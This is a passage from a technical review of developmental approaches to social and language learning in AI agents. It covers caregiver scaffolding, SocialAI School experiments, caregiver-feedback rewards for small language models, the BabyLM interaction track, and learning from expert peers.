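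### Accepting vague pointing first

A caregiver can speed up learning by raising her standards as the infant improves. *Less is More* (Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 model by Cohen and Billard in which a virtual infant learns to point at objects it wants. The caregiver at first accepts a gesture in roughly the right direction. Each time the infant succeeds, she requires the next gesture to be more accurate. The infant learned faster with this caregiver than with one who demanded accuracy from the beginning, though *Less is More* gives no figure for the difference.

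Starting with a loose standard and tightening it should help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an untrained learner points in random directions around a circle. If the caregiver accepts any gesture within 45 degrees of the target, the learner gets its first reward after four attempts on average. If the caregiver insists on 5 degrees, the first reward takes 36 attempts on average. Once the learner with the looser limit always points within 45 degrees, with its gestures spread evenly over that range, the caregiver can tighten the limit to 20 degrees and still accept about 44% of them.

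A rule that tightens the limit after every success can tighten it too fast, because many early successes are luck. A builder could wait for several successes in a row before tightening the limit, and relax it after a run of failures. She should also compare this caregiver with one that tightens the limit on a fixed timetable. If both work equally well, the benefit comes from starting with an easy task, and the caregiver doesn't need to watch the learner's progress.

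### The SocialAI School

The SocialAI School, by Kovač and colleagues, is a free toolkit that generates small simulated rooms for testing social skills. The user chooses which features may vary, such as the type of object or hint and what the learner must do to get help. The program then picks a new combination for each episode.

Each room is a grid. The learner sees the 7 by 7 squares in front of it and can turn, move forward, use an object, or say one of 64 sentences. It gets a reward for eating an apple, and the reward shrinks the longer it takes. An episode lasts at most 80 steps.

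In most rooms the apple is hidden, and the learner must choose between two similar objects, such as two boxes, to get it. Using the wrong one blocks both. A scripted partner can indicate the right one by pointing to it, saying its colour, or saying "Cold", "Medium", "Warm" or "Hot" as the learner moves around. The learner usually has to make eye contact first, and in some rooms it must also say "Help, please". This is a simple form of turn-taking, in which the learner starts the exchange, the partner answers, and the learner acts on the answer.

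The learner receives the partner's gaze and pointing directions as numbers, so it doesn't have to recognise a pointing arm in an image. The experiments therefore test what it does with a gesture.

### Pointing at a new object

In their main pointing experiment, Kovač and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent to use the object its partner pointed to. The objects were boxes, switches, levers, marbles and generators. They also let the agent practise with a single door and no partner, so that it knew how doors worked. Then they tested it with two doors and a partner pointing to one of them.

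Across eight training runs, the agent succeeded on average in 95.2% of training episodes and 45.2% of episodes with two doors. Guessing would succeed about half the time, so the agent got no benefit from the pointing when the objects were doors.

Spoken hints gave the same pattern. Agents reached 95.9% on the training objects when the partner named a colour, and 71.4% when it said how close the agent was. In the second case, two of the eight runs ended at 0% and the other six averaged about 95%. Kovač and colleagues report that neither kind of agent could use the hints with doors.

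Kovač and colleagues conclude that the agent could interpret pointing in a familiar setting but not in a new one. However, the solo practice may have made the test harder than they intended. Whenever the agent saw a door in training, it had no partner and the correct action was to go straight to the door. It may have learned that doors don't require help. A fairer test would give the agent solo practice with every kind of object, so that doors weren't the only objects it had practised with alone.

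### Learning from a demonstration

Another experiment tested whether an agent could learn to use an object by watching a partner. After eye contact, the partner used the object correctly, ate the apple and put everything back. The agent then had to copy the action, for example by pushing a generator or opening a box. If it used the wrong action, it couldn't get the apple in that episode. This time Kovač and colleagues left doors out of training completely, so the demonstration was the only way to know how to use one.

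None of the agents learned to do this. The reason depended partly on their intrinsic reward for variety:

r = T·tanh(Σ C / (N(e) + 1)^M)

The sum covers each kind of square in view, and N(e) is how many times the agent has already encountered that kind in the episode. T, C and M are constants. The square showing the partner counts as a new kind when the partner turns or acts, so this reward encourages the agent to watch the partner.

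Kovač and colleagues tried three strengths of the reward. With the weakest, the agent ignored the partner and solved all the training problems by discovering how each object worked. With the strongest, it made eye contact reliably but was so occupied with the partner that it failed even the training problems. A high training score in this experiment was therefore a sign that the agent hadn't learned to imitate.

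### Swapping roles and judging what a partner sees

Children can learn about a partner's role by playing their own. In a 2012 study, Fletcher and colleagues taught children and apes one role in a joint task and then the other. Children who had played the first role learned the second faster than children who hadn't, but apes had no such advantage.

Kovač and colleagues recreated the study with a marble. One player pushes it across the room, and the other redirects it into a machine that produces an apple for each of them. The researchers trained one agent in the second role and another to do the same job alone, with the marble already in place. The agent trained alone learned how marbles work but nothing about cooperation. Then they trained both agents in the first role.

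The agent that had worked alone learned the new role slightly faster. Kovač and colleagues think this is because the other agent had learned to wait for its partner, and the new role requires pushing the marble immediately. When they added six more cooperative tasks to the training, with both roles in each, the disadvantage disappeared, but experience with a partner still gave no benefit.

An agent also failed to tell when a partner was addressing it. The partner named one of the two colours at random before eye contact, and the right one afterwards. The agent couldn't reliably ignore the first and use the second. The random colour was right half the time, which may have made it hard for the agent to learn to ignore it.

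The results were better when the agent had to judge what its partner could see. The apple was in plain view, but the agent got the reward only if it ate unobserved. The agent did better than one that couldn't perceive the partner, so it was using the partner's position and gaze. It did worse than an agent alone in the room, which could eat at any time, but even an agent that judged the partner's view perfectly would sometimes have to wait. Kovač and colleagues show these differences as curves and give no final scores.

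### Making the conversation easier at first

Scaffolding worked better. The target task required the agent to make eye contact, say "Help, please", and then follow the "Hot" and "Cold" hints to the right object. An agent is unlikely to say the right sentence out of 64 by chance, and guessing gets it the apple about half the time, so it has little incentive to discover the full exchange.

Kovač and colleagues compared three agents, none of which received the reward for variety. The first trained only on the target task. The second started with a mixture of rooms in which the partner required eye contact, the sentence, both or neither. The third agent's mixture also included rooms where the partner fetched the apple and left it for the agent to eat. In the easiest of these, the agent only had to walk over to the apple. The second and third agents each moved on to the target task alone after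 reaching a set success rate.

Only the two scaffolded agents solved the target task, and the one with the wider range of help solved it faster. But an agent rewarded for variety reached 97.9% on the same kind of task without scaffolding.

This partner mixed easy and hard rooms at random and changed its behaviour only once, whereas the caregiver in Cohen and Billard's pointing model responded to each success. Kovač and colleagues suggest that choosing tasks by the learner's recent progress might work better.

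### Language models in the same rooms

The toolkit can also describe a room in words, which lets a language model play. Kovač and colleagues gave six models a few worked examples, the last three steps of the current episode and a request for the next action. They didn't train the models further. In the easier task, the model had to open the only box in the room. In the harder one, there were two boxes, and a partner named the colour of the right one.

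| Agent | One box, no partner (10 episodes) | Two boxes, partner names a colour (20 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 75% |
| text-davinci-003 | 100% | 15% |
| bloom-560m | 10% | 5% |
| Random actions | 0% | 5% |

The other three models scored 90% with one box and no more than 25% with two. They could open a box, but when there were two, they often opened the wrong one or reached neither in the 15 steps allowed.

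To test whether GPT-4 could apply the hint to a new object, Kovač and colleagues replaced the two-box examples with examples using other objects, plus one-box rooms without a partner. GPT-4 succeeded in 11 of 20 episodes (55%), compared with 15 before. They interpret this as guessing, but a difference of four episodes could easily be chance.

These language models date from 2023 or earlier, and the reinforcement learning agents were small networks trained from scratch, so their failures are not much help in predicting what a current model would do. Kovač and colleagues expected that letting language models reason in steps, or training them on the task, would help.

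### Learning about animacy and goals first

A builder can also simplify social learning by teaching basic concepts before the skills that depend on them. Treger and Ullman (2025) tested this in *From Infants to AI*, using cartoon scenes based on experiments by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, who found that infants attribute goals to people and not to objects.

Each scene contains an actor and two objects. An animate actor, such as a girl, goes back to the object she visited before, even if it has moved. An inanimate actor, such as a suitcase, goes back to the place it went before, whatever is there now. The model must predict whether the actor will go left or right.

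Treger and Ullman compared two models with the same design. In both, one network turns each picture into a short description, and another predicts the next move from the descriptions. In the staged model, which they call "cognitive", the description also includes a basic concept, such as whether the girl is animate. The descriptions in the direct model, which they call "naive", leave out this concept.

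| Task | Staged model | Direct model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar actors, new objects, 320 training examples | 100% | about 80% |
| The same with 1,280 examples | 100% | 87% |
| Longer scenes, new actors and new objects | 100% | 65% |
| Longer scenes that also show whether the actor moves by itself | nearly 100% | 60% to 85%, rising with more examples |
| Predicting which object an actor prefers | 100% | about 82% |

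The gaps are large, but in most of these experiments the staged model received the concept as a label. In the last task, its description might say "girl with goal cake". It only had to learn to choose the side with the cake, which is close to being told the answer.

The experiment with self-propelled actors is a better test. Both models saw two extra pictures in which an animate actor moved and an inanimate one stayed still. The staged model first learned to tell animate actors from inanimate ones using 320 examples, and made no mistakes after 20 passes through them. It then needed 640 examples of the prediction task, for a total of 960. The direct model scored 74% with 1,280 examples. Learning in stages was more efficient here, but the builders had chosen which concept to teach first and labelled the examples.

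The SocialAI agent had also learned the parts of its task separately, using a door and following a pointing gesture, but it couldn't combine them. Treger and Ullman's design passes the result of the first stage to the second as a word, so the model doesn't have to learn how the two stages are connected. A builder who teaches in stages may need to provide a similar link, or at least some tasks that require both skills.

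### Telling a social cue from a memorised script

A builder can test whether a learner with a high training score uses its partner by hiding the partner from it. If the score doesn't fall, the learner wasn't using the partner, like the agent in the demonstration experiment that solved every training problem by itself.

If the score falls, the builder still has to find out which part of the partner's behaviour matters. In the SocialAI School, the partner walks to a spot in line with the right object before it points, so a learner could succeed by noticing where the partner stands. The builder can test for this by keeping the walk and removing the pointing, or by having the partner stand where it could point to either object.

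Pointing to the wrong object on purpose gives a direct measure. Suppose there are two objects, and the learner follows the gesture in a fraction f of episodes and guesses in the rest. Its success rates will be:

honest pointing: f + (1 − f)/2

false pointing: (1 − f)/2

The difference between the learner's scores with honest and false pointing is f. A learner that always follows the gesture scores 100% with honest pointing and 0% with false pointing, and one that ignores it scores 50% with both. The builder should turn learning off during this test, or the learner will start to rely less on its partner's gestures.

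Even a learner with an f close to 1 may have learned a separate rule for each object, such as opening the box on the left when the partner points left. To rule this out, the builder needs to test the learner with an object that it can already use but has never seen anyone point to. She should repeat the training with a different object held back each time, since a failure with one object, such as a door, might be due to something peculiar to that object. She can then run the same tests with an unfamiliar partner.

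The comparison agent matters as much as the new task. In the marble experiment, an agent with experience of the second role would probably have learned the first role faster than an untrained agent because it knew how marbles move. Only the comparison with an agent that had practised alone showed that none of this knowledge was about the partner.

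## Using caregiver replies to train a language model

A learner can also get information about its own speech from a caregiver's replies. Caregivers seldom correct a child's grammar outright. But *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* (Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi, 2023) found, in a large set of transcribed conversations, that caregivers were more likely to acknowledge an utterance if it was grammatical, and more likely to ask for clarification if it wasn't.

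Fourtassi (2026), in *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, gives the example of a child who says "Need some milk". The caregiver replies "Hm?", and the child tries again with "I need some milk". "Hm?" doesn't tell the child which word was missing, or even that the problem was grammar, since the caregiver may have misheard. It is hard to test in children whether such a vague signal teaches grammar, because they get many kinds of feedback at once and withholding one kind for years would be unethical. Researchers have therefore tested it on small language models.

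### From a reply to a reward

*Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* (Nikolaus and Fourtassi, 2026) used the method on clarification requests. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, September 2026) extended it to four kinds of feedback. The details below come from the later study.

The researchers first train a small language model, a two-layer version of GPT-2, to predict the next word in caregivers' speech. The speech comes from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations between children and adults. They leave out what the children said, so the model learns from speech similar to what a child hears, without children's mistakes.

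They then go back to the transcripts and pair each child's utterance with the reply that came right after it. A program scores each reply. If it is checking for clarification requests, a reply of "Hm?" counts against the child's utterance "Need some milk".

Next they train a reward model, a separate network that predicts the score of the caregiver's reply from the child's utterance alone. Training minimises the squared error, so the prediction moves towards the average score of replies to similar utterances. Suppose (with invented numbers) that caregivers ask for clarification after 12% of sentences with a missing subject and 8% of complete ones. If a request scores 0 and any other reply scores 1, the reward model should give about 0.88 to "Need some milk" and 0.92 to "I need some milk". This difference is small, but it is a more consistent signal than a single reply such as "Hm?".

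The language model now practises. It gets the first word or two of a caregiver's sentence, completes the sentence, and receives the reward model's score. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring sentences more likely, so "I need some milk" gains on "need some milk". The method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), limits how much the model changes in one update. A common form of the quantity it maximises is

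r(u) − β·log[π(u)/π₀(u)]

where r(u) is the reward for utterance u, π(u) is its probability under the current model, π₀(u) is its probability under the pretrained model, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model. Liu and colleagues ran up to 6,000 updates with 1,024 utterances in each. Any utterance that was shorter than three words or hadn't ended after twenty got −1, which stops the model from collecting rewards with one-word answers.

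Finally, they compare the model with its own earlier version, which had input only. Any difference must come from the fine-tuning.

During practice, the reward model stands in for the average caregiver in the transcripts. It scores each utterance without taking into account what was said before. "Some milk" is a good answer to "What do you want?" and an odd way to open a conversation, but it gets the same score in both cases.

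### Scoring four kinds of feedback

Communicative feedback shows whether the caregiver understood. It includes clarification requests and acknowledgments such as "okay". Liu and colleagues used a trained classifier to find the requests and rules based on keywords and repetition to find the acknowledgments.

Structural alignment means that the caregiver reuses the child's grammatical frame. The program labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, lists the pairs of neighbouring labels, and calculates

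alignment = |C ∩ R| / max(|C|, |R|)

where C is the set of pairs in the child's utterance and R is the set in the reply. "Need some milk" has two pairs, verb–determiner and determiner–noun. The reply "You need some milk?" has both of these and also pronoun–verb, so the score is 2/3. If the child had said "I need some milk", the same reply would have scored 3/3.

The alignment measure covers less than its name suggests. Liu and colleagues illustrate alignment with a child who says "I eat" and a caregiver who answers "Mommy eats too", but this exchange should score 0 under their formula because "I" is a pronoun and "Mommy" is a noun.

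Semantic contingency is how close the reply is in meaning to what the child said. A network turns both into vectors, and the score is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to 0. This differs from the earlier sense of contingency, which is whether a response depends on the learner's act at all.

Affective feedback is warmth. An emotion classifier reads the reply and estimates the probability that it expresses approval, support or affection.

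Liu and colleagues pretrained models on 0.1 million, 1 million and 10 million words. For each size and reward, they used every combination of three random seeds for pretraining, three for fine-tuning and three for generating text, for a total of 27 runs. They sampled up to 10,000 utterances from each run. To identify which were grammatical, they used ChildCG, a classifier trained on human judgements of young children's conversations. They also used a general grammar-correction program as a second measure.

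They also gave the models two tests made of minimal pairs, BLiMP and Zorro. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Zorro uses words that are common in speech to children.

To see how much the method could achieve with an ideal signal, the researchers trained another reward model to recognise grammatical sentences directly. Language models fine-tuned with it scored higher on both minimal-pair tests, BLiMP and Zorro, and produced more grammatical sentences. But the reward model was trained on sentences from those same tests, so the higher scores may partly reflect indirect exposure to the test material. The improvement in the sentences the models generated freely is better evidence that a good enough reward can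 teach a small model some grammar.

### Which replies helped

The table gives the estimated change in the probability that an utterance is grammatical, compared with the input-only model. The estimates use ChildCG and adjust for utterance length and the rate of non-words.

| Reward based on | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +0.077 | +0.060 |
| Clarification requests | +0.050 | +0.031 |
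| Acknowledgments | +0.017 | +0.017 |
| Affective feedback | −0.038 | −0.031 |
| Semantic contingency | −0.092 | −0.061 |

Structural alignment therefore gave about eight more grammatical utterances per hundred at the smaller size and six more at the larger. Every effect was statistically significant at both sizes except that of acknowledgments, which was significant at neither. Liu and colleagues left models pretrained on 0.1 million words out of these estimates because those models produced too many non-words and varied too much between runs.

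All four significant effects were smaller at 10 million words than at 1 million. Models trained on more text may benefit less from feedback, but two sizes aren't enough to show whether any effect would remain at 100 million. The effects may also be slightly less statistically significant than reported, because the 27 runs for each reward start from only three pretrained models and the analysis treats the runs as independent.

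None of the four kinds of feedback reliably improved scores on BLiMP or Zorro. Nikolaus and Fourtassi had found the same with clarification requests alone. Their fine-tuned models produced more grammatical sentences than the input-only models but did no better on the benchmarks.

### How a responsive reply can reward a mistake

Semantic contingency did the most harm, which is surprising because a caregiver who stays on the child's topic has presumably understood the child. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reply may be close in meaning either because the child's sentence was clear or because the caregiver is repeating a faulty sentence in correct form. "You need some milk?" is very close in meaning to "Need some milk". A child who says "I need some milk" may just hear "It's in the fridge", which is less close. If caregivers often reply this way, the reward model will learn to prefer the faulty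 sentence.

This problem should affect structural alignment less, as the milk example shows. The reformulation scores 2/3 after the faulty sentence and 1 after the correct one, because the missing pronoun lowers the score. A measure of meaning would barely separate the two versions, since they differ little in meaning. Fourtassi reports that at least 40% of children's errors leave out an obligatory grammatical element, as this one does. Liu and colleagues' sample sentences from the model trained on semantic contingency include "he a lion" and "what is big truck?".

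This explanation is plausible but untested. A builder could test it by removing all reformulations from the conversations, retraining the reward model, and seeing whether the harm disappears.

The success of structural alignment needs checking too. Liu and colleagues think it works because caregivers, as competent speakers, more readily reuse the well-formed parts of a child's sentence. But some frames are so common in English that a reply will often share them by accident. "That is a duck" would overlap with many sentences a caregiver might say next, including unrelated ones. The reward model may have learned to favour common frames, which are usually grammatical, and the caregivers' responses may have added little. Shuffling the replies within each conversation before training the reward model would test this. If the shuffled version improved grammar just as much, the benefit wouldn't depend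 on caregivers responding to what the child said.

### Does a model that speaks better know more grammar?

A model can make fewer mistakes by avoiding difficult sentences. Suppose it gets 95% of simple statements and 60% of questions right, and produces equal numbers of each. Then 77.5% of its utterances are grammatical. If fine-tuning changes only the mix, to 70% statements and 30% questions, the figure rises to 84.5% even though the model is no better at either kind of sentence. This gain of 7 percentage points, or 0.07, is about the size of the structural alignment effect.

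The printed samples fit this account. All four grammatical samples from the structural alignment model have the same frame, as in "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey", while those from the input-only model are longer and more varied. But a handful of examples proves little, and Liu and colleagues tried to keep the model from settling on a few safe sentences, with precautions such as slightly rewarding varied output and starting the model off with many different opening words. They also argue that learning from negative feedback should narrow the output somewhat, because a learner that gives up ungrammatical options has fewer options left.

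The training may have produced real learning that the benchmarks don't measure. Reinforcement learning acts only on sentences the model produces. If a model often says "he a lion" and rarely attempts "the dogs in the park are jumping", the reward will affect the first kind of sentence much more than the second. According to Fourtassi, children's errors differ from the ones BLiMP and Zorro test, and omissions are a large part of that difference.

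Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their flat benchmark scores suggest caregiver-like rewards didn't teach the kind of general rules these tests measure. But they think it is too early to conclude that the models learned no rules at all, and they propose building new tests from the errors that children and models make.

Such a test could pair "he a lion" with "he is a lion", using nouns and pronouns that never occurred together during fine-tuning. A simpler check would give the model the same difficult openings, such as "where are the", before and after fine-tuning and count the grammatical completions, so that the model couldn't improve by choosing easier sentences. Until somebody reports such a result, the safest reading is that caregiver-like rewards change what a model tends to say.

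### Adding demonstrations by a teacher

A caregiver's reply such as "You need some milk?" also contains the missing word. Liu and colleagues' method turns the whole reply into one number, so the learner never receives the correction. Turing made much the same complaint about teaching by reward and punishment alone.

In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, Ma, Wang and Chai (2024) used a trained GPT-2 to teach an untrained one. Both models complete a sentence from its first five tokens (words or parts of words). The student then learns from both its own completion and the teacher's, each of which receives a reward. One such step follows every three steps of ordinary training on text.

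The reward depends on how advanced a sentence is for the student's age, which they measure in training steps:

r = log(n̂/n)

Here n is the student's current step, and n̂ is the step at which a normally trained model would usually produce such a sentence. With logarithms to base 10, the student earns +1 for producing a sentence typical of step 5,000 at step 500, and −1 for still producing one at step 50,000. To estimate n̂, the researchers collected over 2.5 million writing samples from more than 100 versions of the teacher saved at different points in its training. They then trained a version of LLaMA-2, a much larger language model, to guess the step from the text.

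They measured learning by surprisal, −log₂ P(word), which falls as a model gets better at predicting a word. The table shows when average surprisal for common words crossed the halfway point between its highest and lowest values. It also shows the average crossing point for cutoffs from halfway to 95%. The figures are rounded and come from their reported logarithms. The models were trained on a corpus of under 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech.

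| Training | Steps to the halfway point | Steps averaged over all cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 870 | 1,510 |
| Reading and the student's own attempts | 790 | 1,580 |
| Reading and the teacher's demonstrations | 400 | 1,410 |
| Reading, attempts and demonstrations | 130 | 890 |

The student given both demonstrations and rewards for its own attempts learned about seven times faster by the first measure and 1.7 times faster by the second, so most of the advantage came early. Rewards had almost no effect without demonstrations. Demonstrations alone did better than the combination on the average over cutoffs in two cases: on a corpus of books, and for words from a standard inventory of children's vocabulary.

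This saves steps for the student but doesn't reduce total effort. The teacher had trained for 100,000 steps before the student began its 10,000, and the reward came from a model with 7 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues also measured how quickly the student learned words, so their finding doesn't contradict the flat grammar scores in the other studies. Their result suggests that a builder should let the learner read the caregiver's reply as well as receive a score for it.

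### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge is an annual contest to train language models on no more text than a child might encounter. Its main track, Strict, allows 100 million words. In 2025 the organisers added an interaction track, which Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. In this track, a student model could read up to 100 million words, including anything a teacher model wrote for it, and could write up to 100 million of its own. The teacher could correct or score the student's output or write new material, but the student had no access to the teacher's internal workings or the probabilities it gave to words.

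Four groups entered ten models. The winner used a Llama model to score the student's story endings for coherence, readability and creativity, and used those scores as rewards. Its overall score was 37.6, the average of its scores for language tasks and for resemblance to human readers and learners. The organisers' own interactive model, whose teacher rewrote the student's text, scored 37.3. A plain GPT-2 that only read text scored 36.2, and the best text-only baseline, which had a better design, scored 43.5. On the language tasks alone, the plain GPT-2 scored 55.4 and the winner 54.4. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction can produce good models but isn't yet as effective as training on natural text.

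Another group of entries used conversations between children and caregivers, which is close to this section's subject. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues pretrained a model on 10 million words of such dialogue. It picked a child's real reply over a random one 64.3% of the time. They then fine-tuned it with PPO in four ways, such as rewarding answers that resembled a larger model's answer or that a larger model rated highly. All four lowered the score, to between 60.6% and 63.7%.

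Training directly on pairs of real and random replies raised the score to 68.4%, but the test involved the same kind of choice as the training. BLiMP scores stayed within about one percentage point of the original 56% with every method. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) tried rewarding successful communication. As Padovani and colleagues describe it, one model summarised a passage and earned a reward if another model could answer a question using the summary. This changed how the first model wrote but not its scores on language benchmarks.

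The organisers dropped the separate interaction track for 2026. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain that it had attracted too few entries and that none had outperformed the models in the Strict track. The 2025 scores are slightly more favourable to the interaction track than this suggests. Its winner scored higher overall than the two Strict track winners (36.6 and 35.5), though a model from the accompanying workshop reached 39.0.

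Entrants may still use a teacher in the main tracks, under similar limits. A workshop in Budapest is due to host the 2026 contest between 24 and 29 October. The organisers filtered the 2026 corpus because models trained on the earlier version sometimes produced toxic text and hate speech, which made long exchanges with a teacher hard to sustain.

### What warmth and responsiveness might be for

Semantic contingency and affective feedback are the closest to attunement in these experiments, and both made grammar worse. Models rewarded for the kind of sentence that gets a warm reply also produced longer utterances. Models rewarded for semantic contingency used more content words than the input-only model and a wider vocabulary than models trained on the other kinds of feedback. Liu and colleagues note that the semantic contingency result matches family studies that link caregivers' responses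 to a child's meaning with later growth in the child's vocabulary.

They suggest that longer utterances give a learner more chances to make mistakes. But the estimates already adjust for length, so this probably isn't the whole reason affective feedback lowered the share of grammatical sentences. They also suggest that warmth may encourage infants to vocalise more, which could help them learn to pronounce words. A model that only writes text can't benefit from that.

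Real caregivers also change their responses as a child grows. Bala, Heim and colleagues, in *Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning*, examined how caregivers help children learn to ask and answer questions by restating or affirming what they say and by demonstrating how an adult would say it. They found that the frequency and complexity of this help change as children develop. Liu and colleagues' reward model doesn't change during fine-tuning, so it can't give "need some milk" a high score for a beginner and a lower one for the same learner later. It also takes only words into account, although a caregiver may show that she has understood with a look or a gesture.

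Most importantly, the experiment couldn't detect whether replies help by encouraging a learner to talk more, because a language model in this method produces its next 1,024 utterances regardless of how anyone responded to the last ones. In the experiments on babbling, infants vocalised more when adults answered them, and an infant who vocalises more gets more practice and more replies. Warmth may matter mainly because it keeps a child talking.

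## Training with peers

Most of the partners described so far are there to help the learner. A peer has its own task. It won't slow down to let the learner copy it, and it may compete with the learner for the same toy.

A peer is a poorer teacher than a caregiver, but it has other uses. A learner can compete with a peer and copy what it does, including skills nobody thought to demonstrate. When two agents meet in a narrow corridor, they have to settle who goes first, which is a simple form of negotiation. A peer also has goals that the learner can help or hinder, so a builder can measure the learner's fit as well as its sensitivity.

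### Why a skilled peer may teach nothing

A learner doesn't necessarily learn from an expert in the same environment. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why with a hypothetical example. An expert picks up a key, opens a door and collects a reward on the other side, and the door closes behind it. The learner has seen the door open, which it would hardly ever achieve by chance, but it gets no reward for seeing this.

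Many reinforcement learning methods change the policy in proportion to

Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)·Rₜ

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability of the learner's action in the situation at step t, ∇ gives the change in the network's weights that would make that action more likely, and Rₜ is the reward the learner itself collects afterwards. If the learner collects nothing in the episode, every Rₜ is zero and the whole sum is zero, whatever the expert did. Q-learning has a similar problem. Once all its values have drifted to zero, the target for the open door is 0 + γ·0, so the door gets a value of zero too.

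Ndousse and colleagues tested this in a game called Goal Cycle, played on a 13-by-13 grid with three goals that look alike. Agents earn 1 point for the first goal they reach and 1 for each further goal they reach in the right order. They lose 1.5 points for a wrong goal. The order changes between episodes, and agents aren't told what it is.

With three goals there are only two orders, so a skilled agent can find the right one with a single guess. A beginner that guesses every time averages (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25 points per goal, so it would score higher by stopping after the first goal. Every ordinary agent ended up stopping there, both alone and with experts in view. The experts had learned with a small penalty for wrong guesses, which the researchers gradually raised.

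The remedy was to also train the learner to predict the next image from the current image and its own action. Extra layers in its network make this prediction, and training reduces the average error |sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁|. To predict the next image well, the network has to predict where the expert will go, so an expert's surprising move now produces an error even when the learner gets no reward. Reducing this error improves the layers that the policy also uses.

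With this addition, the learners beat the experts in most runs but learned nothing in some. The successful learners stood still while an expert tried the goals and took any penalties, and then followed that expert. They could also see each agent turn from red to blue as it collected rewards and back to red after a mistake, a cue that real peers may not offer.

These learners were sensitive to the expert but did nothing for it, so they meet the sensitivity criterion in the working definition of attunement but show no fit.

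The habit of following experts did carry over to new environments. Ndousse and colleagues moved the trained learners, without further training, to a game with four goals (and so six possible orders), a set of four rooms and a maze, each with new experts. The learners followed the new experts and did much better than agents trained alone. Agents trained by imitation, which had direct access to the original experts' observations and actions, did worse than those experts in all three environments.

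Learners can also become too dependent on following experts. One learner that always trained with experts got better at solo episodes at first, then worse, because it had stopped exploring when there was nobody to follow. Switching it to 75% solo episodes and 25% with experts restored its solo skill and kept its ability to follow. It then did better alone than agents that had only trained alone, but these results come from a single run.

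### An expert that comes and goes

Bhoopchand and colleagues (2022) wanted an agent that could watch somebody do a task once and then continue the task alone. For *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, they built a three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle with at least four goals, in worlds 16 to 37 metres across. Any correct order also works in reverse, so a random order is right one time in three with four goals and one time in twelve with five.

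The expert was a scripted bot that knew the order. To measure how much the agent got from it, they used

CT = ½·(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½·(A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score. The A's are the agent's scores when the expert stays for the whole episode, never appears, or leaves halfway. Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent scores 0 alone. An agent that follows the expert perfectly but forgets the route as soon as the expert leaves scores 20 when the expert stays and 10 when it leaves halfway, for a CT of 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route scores 20 in both cases, for a CT of 1.

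In a small, flat world, CT rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow an expert, then to nearly 1 as it learned to remember. Later CT fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because it had learned to find the order by experimenting on its own. A low CT can therefore mean either that the agent can't use an expert or that it no longer needs one.

To keep the agent from outgrowing its expert, the program adjusted the worlds to the agent's ability. When CT rose above 0.85, it allowed larger or more cluttered worlds, and when CT fell below 0.75, it narrowed the range again. The agent also had a memory and an attention loss that trained the memory to encode where the other player was. The researchers then removed one ingredient at a time and ran each version ten times.

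| Removed | Result |
|---|---|
| The expert | Failed to solve even part of the task |
| Memory | Failed to solve even part of the task |
| Attention loss | Failed to solve even part of the task |
| The expert's absences | Learned faster, but couldn't continue after the expert left |
| Automatic adjustment of the worlds | Kept up on some tasks only |
| All variation in the worlds | Hardly learned in cluttered test worlds |

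The full agent kept scoring well for several periods of 900 steps after the expert left, although no training episode lasted more than 1,800 steps. When the expert demonstrated one of the two correct directions, the agent went the same way, both while the expert was there and after it left. This is good evidence that the agent learned the route from the expert and didn't just behave differently when the expert was there.

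For tests with people, the researchers replayed recordings of a person walking the route, and the agent reached a CT of 0.85 in empty worlds with four goals. Because the recordings couldn't respond to the agent, the result shows that an agent can learn a route from a partner that doesn't respond to it. This kind of social learning is therefore separate from attunement.

### A more open world

Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) later tried the same ideas in a richer setting. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, they put four agents in a game modelled on Minecraft. Each agent can earn 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, and some achievements depend on others. An agent needs a crafting table to make a pickaxe, but it can use any agent's table.

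Ye and colleagues trained new agents beside experts, with and without a prediction loss like the one in Goal Cycle. CT was −0.010 with the loss and −0.056 without it, and neither differed from zero by more than the margin of error. They conclude that existing methods of social learning don't help in this game.

Their figures suggest a narrower conclusion, because the test had almost no room to detect a benefit. Agents that couldn't see the expert averaged 15.44 achievements, and the expert averaged 15.84. Even an agent that matched the expert in every condition would have had a CT of only (15.84 − 15.44)/15.84, or 0.025. A better test would use achievements that agents seldom reach alone, or compare the agents early in training.

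The agents benefited from each other's tables. When an agent used a table, another agent had built it more than 90% of the time, compared with the 75% expected if they used all four agents' tables equally. Agents training together also reached some difficult achievements, such as placing a furnace, more often than an agent training alone, although their overall scores were similar. Using another agent's table takes no social skill, because an agent doesn't have to know that anybody made it.

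### Rewarding influence over others

An older idea is to reward agents directly for affecting one another. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues gave an agent k the reward

r = αe + βc, with c = Σⱼ D_KL[p(aⱼ|aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ|sⱼ)]

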